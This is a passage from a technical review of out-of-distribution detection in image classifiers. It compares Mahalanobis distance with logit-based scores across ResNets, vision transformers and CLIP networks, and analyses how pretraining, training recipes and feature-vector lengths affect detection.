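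MD can also beat logit-based scores on ResNets. Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 that reached 80.9% accuracy on ImageNet without pretraining on a larger dataset. MD had an FPR95 of 49.5% on it, against 72.0% for MSP and 75.8% for MaxLogit. The margins were similar for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. On NINCO alone, the ResNet-50's FPR95 was 69.9% with MD and 76.0% with MSP, a smaller gap, so most of the benefit lies in far-OOD images.

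On the ResNet-50 of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, MD does worse than MSP, with an AUROC of 63.6% against 78.8%. They took their weights from torchvision, another public library. The small number of training images they used is probably not the main reason for MD's poor result, because using the full training set improved MD++ on the same network by only 1.4 points.

Which score does better on this network also depends on the OOD images. MD had a higher AUROC than MaxLogit on textures (91.1% to 84.6%) and ImageNet-O (86.0% to 74.9%), but a much lower one on plant species (57.6% to 91.6%). ImageNet-O's makers chose images on which another ResNet-50 had been highly confident, which in effect selected against logit-based scores.

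MD fails most severely on a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of other images away. MD's FPR95 on this network is 95.5%, about what a detector would score by accepting 95% of inputs at random. MSP has an FPR95 of 54.0%, and kNN has 47.0%. When Müller and Hein scaled the features to unit length, MD's FPR95 fell to 44.5%, lower than either. The features already contained the useful information, but the lengths of the feature vectors had obscured it.

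MD can also lose to MaxLogit on scene photographs. In the supplement to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan report that MaxLogit beat MD with ImageNet as the ID set and Places365 as the OOD set. Yang and colleagues found the same on Places with their ViT, where MaxLogit had an AUROC of 79.0% and MD had 70.9%. With Swin, however, MD did better, at 84.1% to MaxLogit's 80.1%. Places is heavily contaminated, so all of these figures are hard to interpret as evidence about either score.

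Finally, MD can fail on images that no human would mistake for an object. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested all 26 models on their 17 sets of synthetic images, and MD, RMD and ViM each failed on several sets for at least 21 of the models. On a ConvNeXt, MD accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. A camera with its lens cap on could produce a plain black image. MD did not have this problem on the pretrained ViT where it performed best on NINCO.

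Müller and Hein trace these failures to short feature vectors, which MD tends to rate as familiar on the affected networks. Scaling the features reduced the number of failed sets from 5 to 0 on a ConvNeXtV2, from 10 to 0 on a SwinV2 and from 14 to 0 on a CLIP model. Before scaling, a detector could do well on average on natural photographs and still fail on blank frames.

### Classes that defeat the best detector

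Even where MD works best on average, it barely detects some classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested their best detector, MD on the pretrained ViT, on each of the 64 classes of NINCO. It accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions, an ImageNet class. It also accepted 91% of the cat-faced spiders, which resemble ImageNet's barn spiders.

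Those are hard for people as well. But the same detector also accepted 84% of the donuts (which the classifier confused with bagels), 73% of the chicken quesadillas (with burritos) and 69% of the plates of spaghetti bolognese (with carbonara). Mahalanobis distance on a ConvNeXt rarely did better on the classes where the ViT had trouble.

The images contain enough information for a network to tell fur seals from sea lions. A ViT trained on the ImageNet-21k classes, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. Training on 1,000 classes that include sea lions but not fur seals does not require a classifier to distinguish the two, and a distance computed from its features can only reflect differences that those features preserve.

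These figures are all for images that nobody altered to fool the detector. An attacker may be able to move an OOD image's features close to those of an ID class by making small changes to its pixels.

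## Is the cause the architecture, the pretraining or the training recipe?

The vision transformers on which MD does best differ from small convolutional networks in their architecture, their pretraining on a larger dataset, and their training recipe (the loss, data augmentation, regularization and learning rate). Comparisons that hold some of these fixed suggest that whether MD beats the logit-based scores depends most on the recipe. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k makes both kinds of score much better, but usually shrinks MD's lead over MaxLogit. The architecture matters least, and MD can do well on networks without attention.

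### Other designs with the same pretraining data

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared a ViT, BiT and MLP-Mixer, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. BiT is a convolutional ResNet. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches as a ViT does, but mixes them using weights that are the same for every image instead of attention. They fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10 and used the other dataset as the OOD set. The figures in the table are percentages, and those for the two scores are AUROC.

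| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 as ID: MD | MSP | CIFAR-10 as ID: MD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 95.5 | 85.9 |
| BiT ResNet-101, three times wider | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 94.6 | 85.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 |

The Mixer nearly matches the ViT, so attention isn't necessary for good detection. The large BiT does worse than both despite slightly higher accuracy, which suggests that either the design of the ResNets or how they were trained hurts detection.

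But MD's lead over MSP is not consistently larger on the ViT than on the BiT models. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, MD leads MSP by almost 10 points on the smaller BiT and by less than one on the ViT. The ViT does better than the smaller BiT with both scores, and its MSP result is high enough to leave MD little room for improvement. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, MD's lead is less than one point on the smaller BiT, 6.4 on the larger one and 3.6 on the ViT.

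Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps ViT and Mixer more than BiT. Their table can't establish this, because it has no version of any of these networks without pretraining.

Results on ImageNet help here, since many designs exist in versions trained on ImageNet-1k alone. In the 44-model comparison of Müller and Hein, MD's average FPR95 on such networks is similar across very different designs:

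- 49.6% on the augreg ViT-B/16
- 51.5% on DeiT3-B and 47.9% on SwinV2-B, both transformers
- 54.2% on ConvNeXt-B and 46.3% on ConvNeXtV2-B
- 46.0% on EfficientNetV2-M
- 49.5% on the ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy

The worst and best of these differ by about eight points. MaxLogit varies more, from 57.3% to 75.8%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar pattern on NINCO when they took the best detection score for each classifier. Twelve networks without outside pretraining, including ResNet-50 and several transformers, had FPR95 values between 53.7% and 64.1%. All nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k alone did better, with values between 27.5% and 53.2%.

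The older convolutional networks are a partial exception. Plain MD had an FPR95 of 83.5% on an unpretrained BiT and 85.9% on a ResNet-50, compared with 60.0% to 69.0% on the unpretrained transformers. However, the ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested, which had different weights, had an FPR95 of 69.9% on the same test set. The same architecture can therefore have an FPR95 just above the transformers' range or far above it.

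### Pretraining with and without labels

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k normally means learning to predict its labels. To test how much the labels contribute, Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. This model reached only 88.95% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so for a fairer comparison they stopped fine-tuning a label-pretrained ViT early, at 88.71%.

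| ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | MD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, no labels in pretraining | 88.95 | 88.78 | 81.25 |
| Labels in pretraining, stopped early | 88.71 | 93.05 | 88.82 |
| Labels in pretraining, full fine-tuning | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 |

At similar accuracy, the label-pretrained network is 4.3 points better with MD and 7.6 points better with MSP. Labels therefore help both scores, but they help MSP more. MD's lead over MSP is largest on the DINO network, at 7.5 points, and falls to 4.2 on the early-stopped network.

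The amount of pretraining data may differ too. Fort and colleagues describe the DINO network as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but the DINO models Caron and colleagues originally released were pretrained on ImageNet-1k. If Fort and colleagues used one of those, some of the gap comes from the smaller pretraining dataset.

Matching the accuracy of the networks being compared matters because detection improves during fine-tuning. In an appendix, Fort and colleagues plot the AUROC of a ViT-B/16 against its accuracy during fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, and the points fall along a nearly straight, rising line. Larger ViTs fall close to the same line. A ViT-L/16 with 94.73% accuracy reached an AUROC of 97.98% with Mahalanobis distance and 94.28% with maximum softmax probability. The large BiT falls far below the line, so accuracy can't predict detection performance across different families of networks.

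### The same network with and without ImageNet-21k

Müller and Hein's results include ten networks in two versions, one trained only on ImageNet-1k and one also trained on ImageNet-21k with its labels. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD sets. The lead is MaxLogit's FPR95 minus MD's, so a positive lead means MD did better.

| Network | 1k: MaxLogit | 1k: MD | 1k: lead | 21k: MaxLogit | 21k: MD | 21k: lead |
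|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 augreg | 60.0 | 49.3 | 10.7 | 41.7 | 36.7 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B/16 augreg | 60.1 | 49.6 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 25.7 | 8.9 |
| DeiT3-S | 52.2 | 52.4 | −0.2 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 4.2 |
| DeiT3-B | 64.4 | 51.5 | 12.9 | 52.0 | 39.8 | 12.2 |
| DeiT3-L | 64.0 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 46.9 | 34.9 | 12.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 70.2 | 54.2 | 16.0 | 37.3 | 33.6 | 3.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 58.9 | 55.4 | 3.5 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 6.1 |
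| ConvNeXtV2-B | 59.5 | 46.3 | 13.2 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 4.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.6 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 60.5 | 47.9 | 12.6 | 35.3 | 41.6 | −6.3 |

Pretraining lowers MD's FPR95 in all ten pairs, by 14.6 points on average. It lowers kNN's by an average of 19.9 points and MaxLogit's by 21.0, so MD's average lead over MaxLogit falls from 11.4 points to 5.0. That lead shrinks in eight of the ten pairs and reverses on SwinV2-B.

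MD's lead over MSP, by contrast, grows in seven of the ten pairs, and its average rises from 11.4 to 12.8 points. On the ImageNet-1k versions, MSP and MaxLogit have the same average FPR95, 60.8%. After pretraining, MaxLogit is almost 8 points better than MSP. Using MSP as the only baseline would therefore make pretraining appear to favour distance-based scores, although MaxLogit benefits even more.

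The comparison depends on how well the two versions in each pair are matched. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested some of the same designs and recorded the image sizes, so their accuracies provide a partial check. For DeiT3-B and ConvNeXt-B, the accuracies of both versions agree between the two studies, which suggests that these pairs are well matched. The SwinV2-B pair seems less well matched. Its pretrained version has an accuracy of 87.1%, while the version for 256-pixel images has 86.3%, so the pretrained version probably takes larger images than its partner.

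Image size doesn't explain the reversal. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested SwinV2-B on NINCO with and without pretraining, both at 256 pixels. Pretraining lowered MaxLogit's FPR95 from 67.6% to 41.1%, but MD's only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

In their other pairs, the benefit of pretraining to MD varies widely. On a ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels, pretraining lowered MD's FPR95 on NINCO from 60.0% to 27.5%. It helped about as much on BiT, a ResNet, where MD's FPR95 fell from 83.5% to 50.0% and MD went from slightly worse than MaxLogit to 12 points better. On EfficientNetV2-M, MD didn't improve, with an FPR95 of 62.5% without pretraining and 62.9% with it. ViT and BiT come from overlapping teams at Google, so shared training habits could explain why these two benefit most, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those habits.

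Even a well-matched pair of networks differs in several ways at once. ImageNet-21k has more classes than ImageNet-1k and roughly ten times as many images, so a network trained for the same number of passes over it also gets about ten times as much training.

### How the recipe changes the result

Müller and Hein tested four versions of ViT-B/16 that were all pretrained on ImageNet-21k but with different training recipes. MD's average FPR95 was 25.7% on the augreg version, 30.9% on the original, 47.1% on one called "miil" and 54.2% on augreg2. This range of 28.5 points is larger than the 23.9 points by which ImageNet-21k pretraining lowers MD's average FPR95 on the augreg version. MD beats MaxLogit on the augreg and original versions and loses to it on the other two. High accuracy doesn't ensure that MD works well, since augreg2 is the most accurate of the four.

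According to the timm library, the augreg team pretrained augreg2, and the library's author fine-tuned it again with additional augmentation and regularization. If that is right, changing the last stage of training alone doubled MD's error.

The most systematic evidence comes from Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, who tested 296 ViTs. Of these, 222 came from the experiments behind the augreg recipe, in which Steiner and colleagues had trained ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 networks on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. They had varied the settings in a grid:

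- seven levels of data augmentation
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, either on or off
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at 0.03 or 0.1
- a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.03 for the 20,000 steps of fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k

Müller and Hein scored each network on NINCO and on the 17 sets of synthetic images that Bitterwolf and colleagues designed. They give full results for 27 pretrained ViT-B/16 networks, each fine-tuned at both learning rates. The next table shows the averages of these results, with FPR95 in percent.

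| Fine-tuning rate | Weight decay in pretraining | Networks | MaxLogit, NINCO | MD, NINCO | MD, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 14 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 13 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 24.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 14 | 49.2 | 37.9 | 51.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 47.8 | 38.0 | 57.6 |

MD beats MaxLogit on NINCO for all 54 fine-tuned networks, so its advantage is robust within this family. The lower learning rate still widens the gap, from 10.6 points to 15.4, because MD improves and MaxLogit gets slightly worse. MD falls below 30% on three networks, all fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01.

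The effect on synthetic images is much larger. With a learning rate of 0.03, MD's FPR95 on them ranges from 27.5% to 83.1%, and every network fails at least six of the 17 sets. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the higher weight decay, 13 of the 14 networks pass every set, and the other fails one set. MaxLogit misses at most 2.3% of these images under any of the settings.

Again, accuracy does not reveal the problem. One network, pretrained with medium augmentation and a weight decay of 0.1, reached 83.9% accuracy when fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.03 and 84.5% at 0.01. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 48.1% of the synthetic images as familiar when it used the first version and none when it used the second.

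Müller and Hein suggest that higher weight decay gives the features a structure that suits MD, and that gentle fine-tuning preserves it. The data fit this explanation but don't test it, because Müller and Hein did not measure the structure directly. On NINCO, every one of these networks did worse with MD before fine-tuning than after, so less fine-tuning is not always better.

They advise choosing networks pretrained with higher weight decay, preferring those with the best accuracy on the pretraining task, and fine-tuning them at the lower learning rate. Among such networks, higher pretraining accuracy went with a lower FPR95 on NINCO (τ = −0.72).

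Settings that help MD may not help MaxLogit, and vice versa. However, for networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, stronger augmentation improved both scores on NINCO. MD could still beat MaxLogit there, but it often failed badly on the synthetic images, sometimes with an FPR95 above 65% even after strong augmentation.

### Networks that first learned from captions or hidden patches

The remaining 74 networks in the 2024 study were CLIP models that Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k with many different settings. On these, MD and similar scores commonly had an FPR95 above 90%, and MaxLogit did best. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training, which compares images and captions by cosine similarity, gives the features a structure that current distance-based scores don't capture.

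CLIP pretraining alone can't be the reason. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested four other CLIP networks on NINCO. After CLIP pretraining, two were trained directly on ImageNet-1k, and two were first trained on the labels of ImageNet-12k, a 12,000-class subset of ImageNet. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Source of the CLIP weights | Stage before ImageNet-1k | MSP | MaxLogit | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
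| LAION-2B captions | none | 61.9 | 61.6 | 52.7 |
| LAION-2B captions | ImageNet-12k | 50.2 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| OpenAI | none | 64.9 | 64.9 | 55.7 |
| OpenAI | ImageNet-12k | 48.8 | 43.7 | 57.7 |

MD beats MaxLogit by about nine points without the extra labelled stage. Adding that stage improves MaxLogit by 14 and 21 points but barely changes MD, so MaxLogit then wins.

Müller and Hein's larger comparison gives broadly similar results. On three CLIP networks with an ImageNet-12k stage, MaxLogit and MD have average FPR95s of 37.2% and 43.2% (base size), 26.5% and 28.2% (large), and 27.7% and 27.1% (huge). On a network pretrained with SigLIP, a related method, and apparently without such a stage, MD does better, with 28.8% against MaxLogit's 41.8%.

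It is unclear why MD failed so badly on the networks of Wortsman and colleagues. The cause could be their larger patches, their different fine-tuning settings or the lengths of their feature vectors. CLIP is trained with cosine similarity, which ignores length, so its training does not directly keep lengths regular. On the base-size CLIP network in the larger comparison, scaling the features to unit length lowered MD's FPR95 from 43.2% to 28.1%, well below MaxLogit's.

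Masked image modelling also pretrains without labels, by teaching the network to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. The EVA02 transformers in the same comparison were first trained this way. MD leads MaxLogit by 12.1 points on the tiny EVA02 and 12.9 on the small one, but by only 3.3 and 4.6 on the base and large versions, which also trained on ImageNet-21k labels. Because those two versions are also larger, this is weaker evidence than the CLIP pairs, but it supports the same conclusion. MD's absolute results are still excellent. Its FPR95 of 19.7% on the large EVA02 is its lowest on any of the 44 networks.

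### When the logits are the problem

If a training recipe makes the logits less useful for detection, MD can outperform logit-based detectors by a wide margin without being especially good. Müller and Hein's tests of two differently trained versions of ResNet-50 illustrate this. FPR95 is again in percent, averaged over five OOD sets.

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
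| Trained for high accuracy | 80.9 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 95.9 | 49.5 |
| Trained with a supervised contrastive loss | 78.7 | 54.0 | 48.4 | 47.3 | 95.5 |

On the more accurate network, MD beats MaxLogit by 26 points, mostly because the logits do so poorly there. MD's 49.5% is slightly worse than Energy's result on the other network. On the contrastive version, the logits work but MD doesn't.

Comparing MaxLogit with MSP is a simple way to look for this kind of damage in the other networks. MSP ignores the overall level of the logits, so if MaxLogit does worse than MSP, that level is making detection worse. This happens on 11 of the 44 networks: the three ordinary ResNets, all three EfficientNetV2s, two DeiT3s, one ConvNeXt, one ConvNeXtV2 and the MLP-Mixer. Of these, only the Mixer was pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

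MD's average lead over MaxLogit is 17.4 points on these 11 networks. On the other 33 it is 2.9, or 4.5 without the contrastive ResNet-50. A quarter of the networks therefore account for about two thirds of MD's total lead. This also helps explain why pretraining shrinks the lead. In five of the ten pairs of networks above, MaxLogit before pretraining was no better than MSP or less than half a point ahead, and after pretraining it was well ahead in all five.

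It is less certain which part of the training recipe harms logit-based detectors. Label smoothing is a plausible cause, because it trains a network towards probabilities slightly below 1 for the correct class, which discourages the very large logits that normally mark a familiar input. Strong augmentation alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since it improved MaxLogit on the ImageNet-1k networks in the 2024 study.

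Damaged logits don't explain every case where MD does better. On the augreg ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining, MaxLogit has an FPR95 of 34.6%, one of its better results, and MD's is still 8.9 points lower.

### Has the network already seen the "unseen" classes?

A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k may have already learned to recognise the objects that a test uses as unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this objection about CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, since many CIFAR-100 classes also appear in ImageNet-21k. If prior exposure helps a detector, its results would overstate how well it handles objects that are new to the network. The test still measures OOD detection, because OOD refers only to the classes of the final classifier, but the results might not carry over to unfamiliar inputs in deployment.

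Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the 64 classes of NINCO against the 21,843 classes of ImageNet-21k. They found an overlap for 55 classes and none for nine, and scored the two groups separately. The results for seven pretrained networks, as FPR95 in percent, are:

| Pretrained network | Nine new classes: MaxLogit | MD | 55 overlapping classes: MaxLogit | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 41.8 | 31.7 | 37.2 | 26.8 |
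| BiT | 62.2 | 40.9 | 62.0 | 51.5 |
| DeiT3-B, 384 pixels | 71.1 | 43.0 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| DeiT3-B, 224 pixels | 72.8 | 47.7 | 57.0 | 62.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 60.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 | 52.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 58.7 | 40.1 | 38.2 | 66.5 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 51.8 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 65.3 |

MD beats MaxLogit on all seven networks for the nine new classes, but only on the ViT and BiT for the overlapping classes. MD does poorly on SwinV2-B only because of classes that were probably in the network's pretraining data.

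The two groups of classes could differ in difficulty, so the right comparison is with the same designs trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Pretraining lowered MD's FPR95 by an average of 21.2 points on the new classes and 13.5 on the overlapping ones. It lowered MaxLogit's by an average of 13.2 points on the new classes and 23.2 on the overlapping ones. Prior exposure to the classes seems to have helped MaxLogit more than MD. The ViT is the only one of the seven designs on which MD's FPR95 fell more on the overlapping classes (33.8 points) than on the new ones (24.9).

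Nine classes is a small sample, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the groups differ in size and difficulty. They saw no substantial difference between pretrained and other networks. Their data are therefore good evidence against the idea that MD outperforms other detectors because the classes are familiar, but only weak evidence that familiarity makes MD worse.

Mahalanobis distance's losses to MaxLogit on SSB-hard are consistent with the NINCO results, since all SSB-hard images come from ImageNet-21k. But SSB-hard contains many in-distribution images, which could also be the cause.

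The objection is harder to dismiss for the CIFAR results. The DINO network was pretrained without labels for the CIFAR-10 classes, and MD still reached an AUROC of 88.8% on it, so labels for the OOD classes aren't essential. But MD did 4.3 points better on the label-pretrained ViT, which had similar accuracy, and some of that difference could come from pretraining with labels for those classes.

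## Do pretrained transformers fit the shared-covariance assumption better?

A few pretrained transformers fit the shared-covariance assumption better. MD assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance, and Müller and Hein attribute its uneven results to how well models meet these two assumptions. The augreg ViT-B/16 nearly satisfies both. SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, also transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, violate the shared-covariance assumption more than any of the four ConvNeXts in the same comparison.

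Much of the misfit comes from feature vectors that differ too much in length. Scaling them to unit length usually improves MD on both convolutional networks and transformers. But the quality of the fit doesn't reliably predict which networks suit MD, since two networks with a bad fit do about as well on NINCO as the augreg ViT.

### When classes differ in spread

Suppose there is a single feature and two equally common classes, with means far apart and variances of 1 and 4. The shared variance is the average, 2.5, so a point 4 units from the mean of either class has an MD of $4^2/2.5=6.4$. With separate variances, its MD would be 16 near the first class, where it is four standard deviations from the mean, and 4 near the second, where it is two.

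With a threshold 3.3 units from each class mean, a detector that uses the shared variance accepts 95% of ID inputs. It rejects 9.9% of the wide class and 0.1% of the narrow one, but accepts an OOD input three standard deviations from the narrow class's mean.

A difference in length alone can produce these variances. If one class's feature vectors are twice as long as another's but otherwise arranged the same way, their standard deviations are twice as large and their variances four times as large.

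Müller and Hein found a similar imbalance on SwinV2-B. At the usual threshold, MD wrongly rejected 5% of the ImageNet test images, and these came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. If every image were equally likely to be rejected, they would come from about 923 classes. Scaling the features to unit length raised the number to 728, which closes about a third of the gap. Covariance need not explain the rest, since some classes contain more odd or mislabelled pictures than others.

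Gaussian mixture models can give each class its own covariance, but the one that Müller and Hein fitted to normalized features had an average FPR95 of 56.3% on their 44 networks, compared with 34.9% for MD++. A likely reason is that each class has too few images to estimate its own matrix reliably, so a shared matrix can work better even when the classes' covariances differ.

### How much should feature lengths vary?

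In a space with many dimensions, Gaussian vectors have nearly equal lengths. For a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the size of a ViT-B's features, the squared length is a sum of 768 independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 768 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1536}\approx39$. The length is therefore about $\sqrt{768}\approx27.7$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

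Müller and Hein prove a version of this for any Gaussian. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix and $\mu_i$ is the component of the mean along it, their formulas simplify to

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2=\sum_i(\lambda_i+\mu_i^2),\qquad \text{Var}\lVert z\rVert^2=\sum_i(2\lambda_i^2+4\lambda_i\mu_i^2)$$

The lengths are nearly equal unless a few directions hold most of the variance. If one direction dominates, the lengths vary widely even for a perfect Gaussian, so a wide spread doesn't by itself refute the assumption.

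Artificial feature vectors were drawn for every class from a Gaussian with the means and shared covariance estimated for SwinV2-B. The lengths of these vectors stayed close to their averages. The lengths of the real vectors varied much more, both across and within classes, and had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian produces. DeiT3's feature lengths also varied strongly across and within classes.

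Among four ViT-B/16 networks that differed only in their training, three had vector lengths that varied widely, some skewed towards long vectors and others towards short ones. Only the augreg network had lengths about as regular as the Gaussian model predicts.

SwinV2 and DeiT3 both use layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, but neither has Gaussian features. This contradicts an older argument for using MD on transformers. *OODformer* (Koner et al., 2021) claimed that layer normalization makes the features normally distributed. Layer normalization subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries and divides by their standard deviation, which doesn't make any one entry Gaussian across images. It would give all 768-dimensional vectors the same length, 27.7, but the layer then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, so the lengths can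 vary again.

### Measuring the fit

Quantile plots test the shape of the distribution more directly. For each training image, Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from the features, took the component along one direction and divided it by the standard deviation. They sorted the results, over a million per network, and plotted them against the values expected from a normal distribution. If the features were normally distributed, the points would lie on a diagonal line.

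For SwinV2 and DeiT3, the ends of the plots bent far from the diagonal in all three directions shown, which again indicates heavy tails. The plots for the augreg ViT stayed close to the diagonal. Scaling the features to unit length moved the SwinV2 and DeiT3 plots towards the diagonal and left the augreg ViT plots almost unchanged.

These plots can't test the two assumptions separately, because they pool the classes. In the one-dimensional example, each class is Gaussian, but the pooled data still have heavy tails, with about 0.9% of values more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. Unequal variances could therefore account for some of the bending. The varying lengths within single classes are better evidence that the classes aren't Gaussian.

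The second assumption has its own test, a score for how far each class's covariance $\Sigma_c$ differs from the shared covariance $\Sigma$. First, rescale the feature space so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. The difference between the two covariances becomes

$$A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

In the rescaled space, class $c$ has variance $1+u^\top A_c u$ along a direction $u$, so $u^\top A_c u$ is the relative error of the shared variance in that direction. Müller and Hein square this error and average it over all directions in the $d$-dimensional space:

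$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^\top A_c u)^2\big]=\frac{2\,\text{tr}(A_c^2)+\text{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

The formula follows from two averages over random unit vectors, $\mathbb{E}[u_i^4]=3/(d(d+2))$ and $\mathbb{E}[u_i^2u_j^2]=1/(d(d+2))$ for $i\neq j$. The last step is to average over classes. A score of zero means all classes have the same covariance. The one-dimensional example has a score of 0.36 because both class variances differ from the shared variance of 2.5 by 60% of that value.

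The table lists the scores for the eleven networks they measured, together with the FPR95 on NINCO, in percent.

| Network | Extra labelled data | Deviation | Deviation, normalized | MD | MD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 augreg | ImageNet-21k | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B/16 miil | ImageNet-21k | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2 | 35.4 |
| ViT-B/16 augreg2 | ImageNet-21k | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
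| ViT-B/16 CLIP | ImageNet-12k | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.17 | 0.11 | 48.7 | 28.8 |
| EVA02-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7 | 23.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 0.22 | 0.12 | 64.6 | 50.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | none | 0.22 | 0.14 | 58.9 | 44.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| DeiT3-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2 | 31.3 |

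The square root of each score gives the typical error from using the shared variance for a single class, which is about 51% on SwinV2-B and about 22% on the augreg ViT. Even the augreg ViT doesn't satisfy the assumption exactly, because if its features were Gaussian with identical covariances, sampling error with 1,200 images per class would produce a score of only about 0.002.

Pretraining has no consistent effect on the fit. The score is lower for the pretrained ConvNeXt-B than for the unpretrained one (0.17 against 0.22), but about the same for ConvNeXtV2-B with and without pretraining.

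The deviation score mostly measures differences in overall size. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction mixes all the eigenvectors of $A_c$, so opposite errors cancel. With $d=1024$, a class with 50% too much variance along half of the eigenvectors and 50% too little along the other half would score only 0.0005, while a class with 50% too much variance in every direction would score 0.25. The score is therefore good at finding classes whose features are too long or too short, but a class can have a low score even if its covariance has a very different shape.

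### Why short feature vectors pass as familiar

On SwinV2-B, the length of the feature vector directly affects the detector's decisions. Müller and Hein plotted each test image's feature vector length against its Mahalanobis distance and found that longer vectors had larger distances in both ImageNet and NINCO. ConvNeXt and CLIP networks showed the same correlation, but the augreg ViT did not.

One cause is that average feature length differs between classes. Classes with long features contribute large variances to the shared covariance, and MD divides by those variances, so a deviation that is large for a class with short features looks small. Long features also produce large distances for some ID images, which raises the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

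To test the effect of length separately from direction, Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2-B features of every NINCO image by a factor $\alpha$ and left the ImageNet features unchanged. MD accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images at their original length, none at twice that length, and all of them from half that length down to $\alpha=0$, where every feature vector is zero.

Expanding the distance shows how this can happen:

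$$\text{MD}_c(\alpha z)=\alpha^2 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-2\alpha\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

For large $\alpha$ the first term dominates, so the detector treats any sufficiently long vector as unfamiliar. At $\alpha=0$ only the last term remains, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin to the class mean. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, so the squared distance of a training image from its own class mean averages 1,024, and the threshold is normally higher. If the squared distance from the origin to any class mean is below the threshold, the detector accepts a vector of zeros.

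Even a detector with a perfect Gaussian fit would normally reject the doubled vectors, because MD eventually grows with vector length on any network. Accepting the zero vector is a stronger sign of a poor fit. It means that the clusters of ID features, as modelled with the shared covariance, extend to the origin, where ordinary photographs may have no features.

On many networks, the OOD photographs in NINCO had longer feature vectors on average than ImageNet images, whereas earlier work had treated short vectors as a sign of unfamiliarity. On SwinV2-B, though, a large share of the NINCO images had fairly short vectors, and MD tended to miss these.

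### Black frames and other synthetic images

Blank images and others with little variation often cause only small activations in the network, so their feature vectors tend to be short. Müller and Hein found that synthetic images like those in NINCO's unit tests had fairly short feature vectors on most networks. They use this to explain why MD can detect an unfamiliar animal but accept a black rectangle.

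Results from Bitterwolf and colleagues support this account. They ran 17 tests on each of 26 networks. Scores based on the cosine between an image's features and a reference vector for each class, which ignore the features' length, failed several tests on only seven networks, compared with at least 21 for MD.

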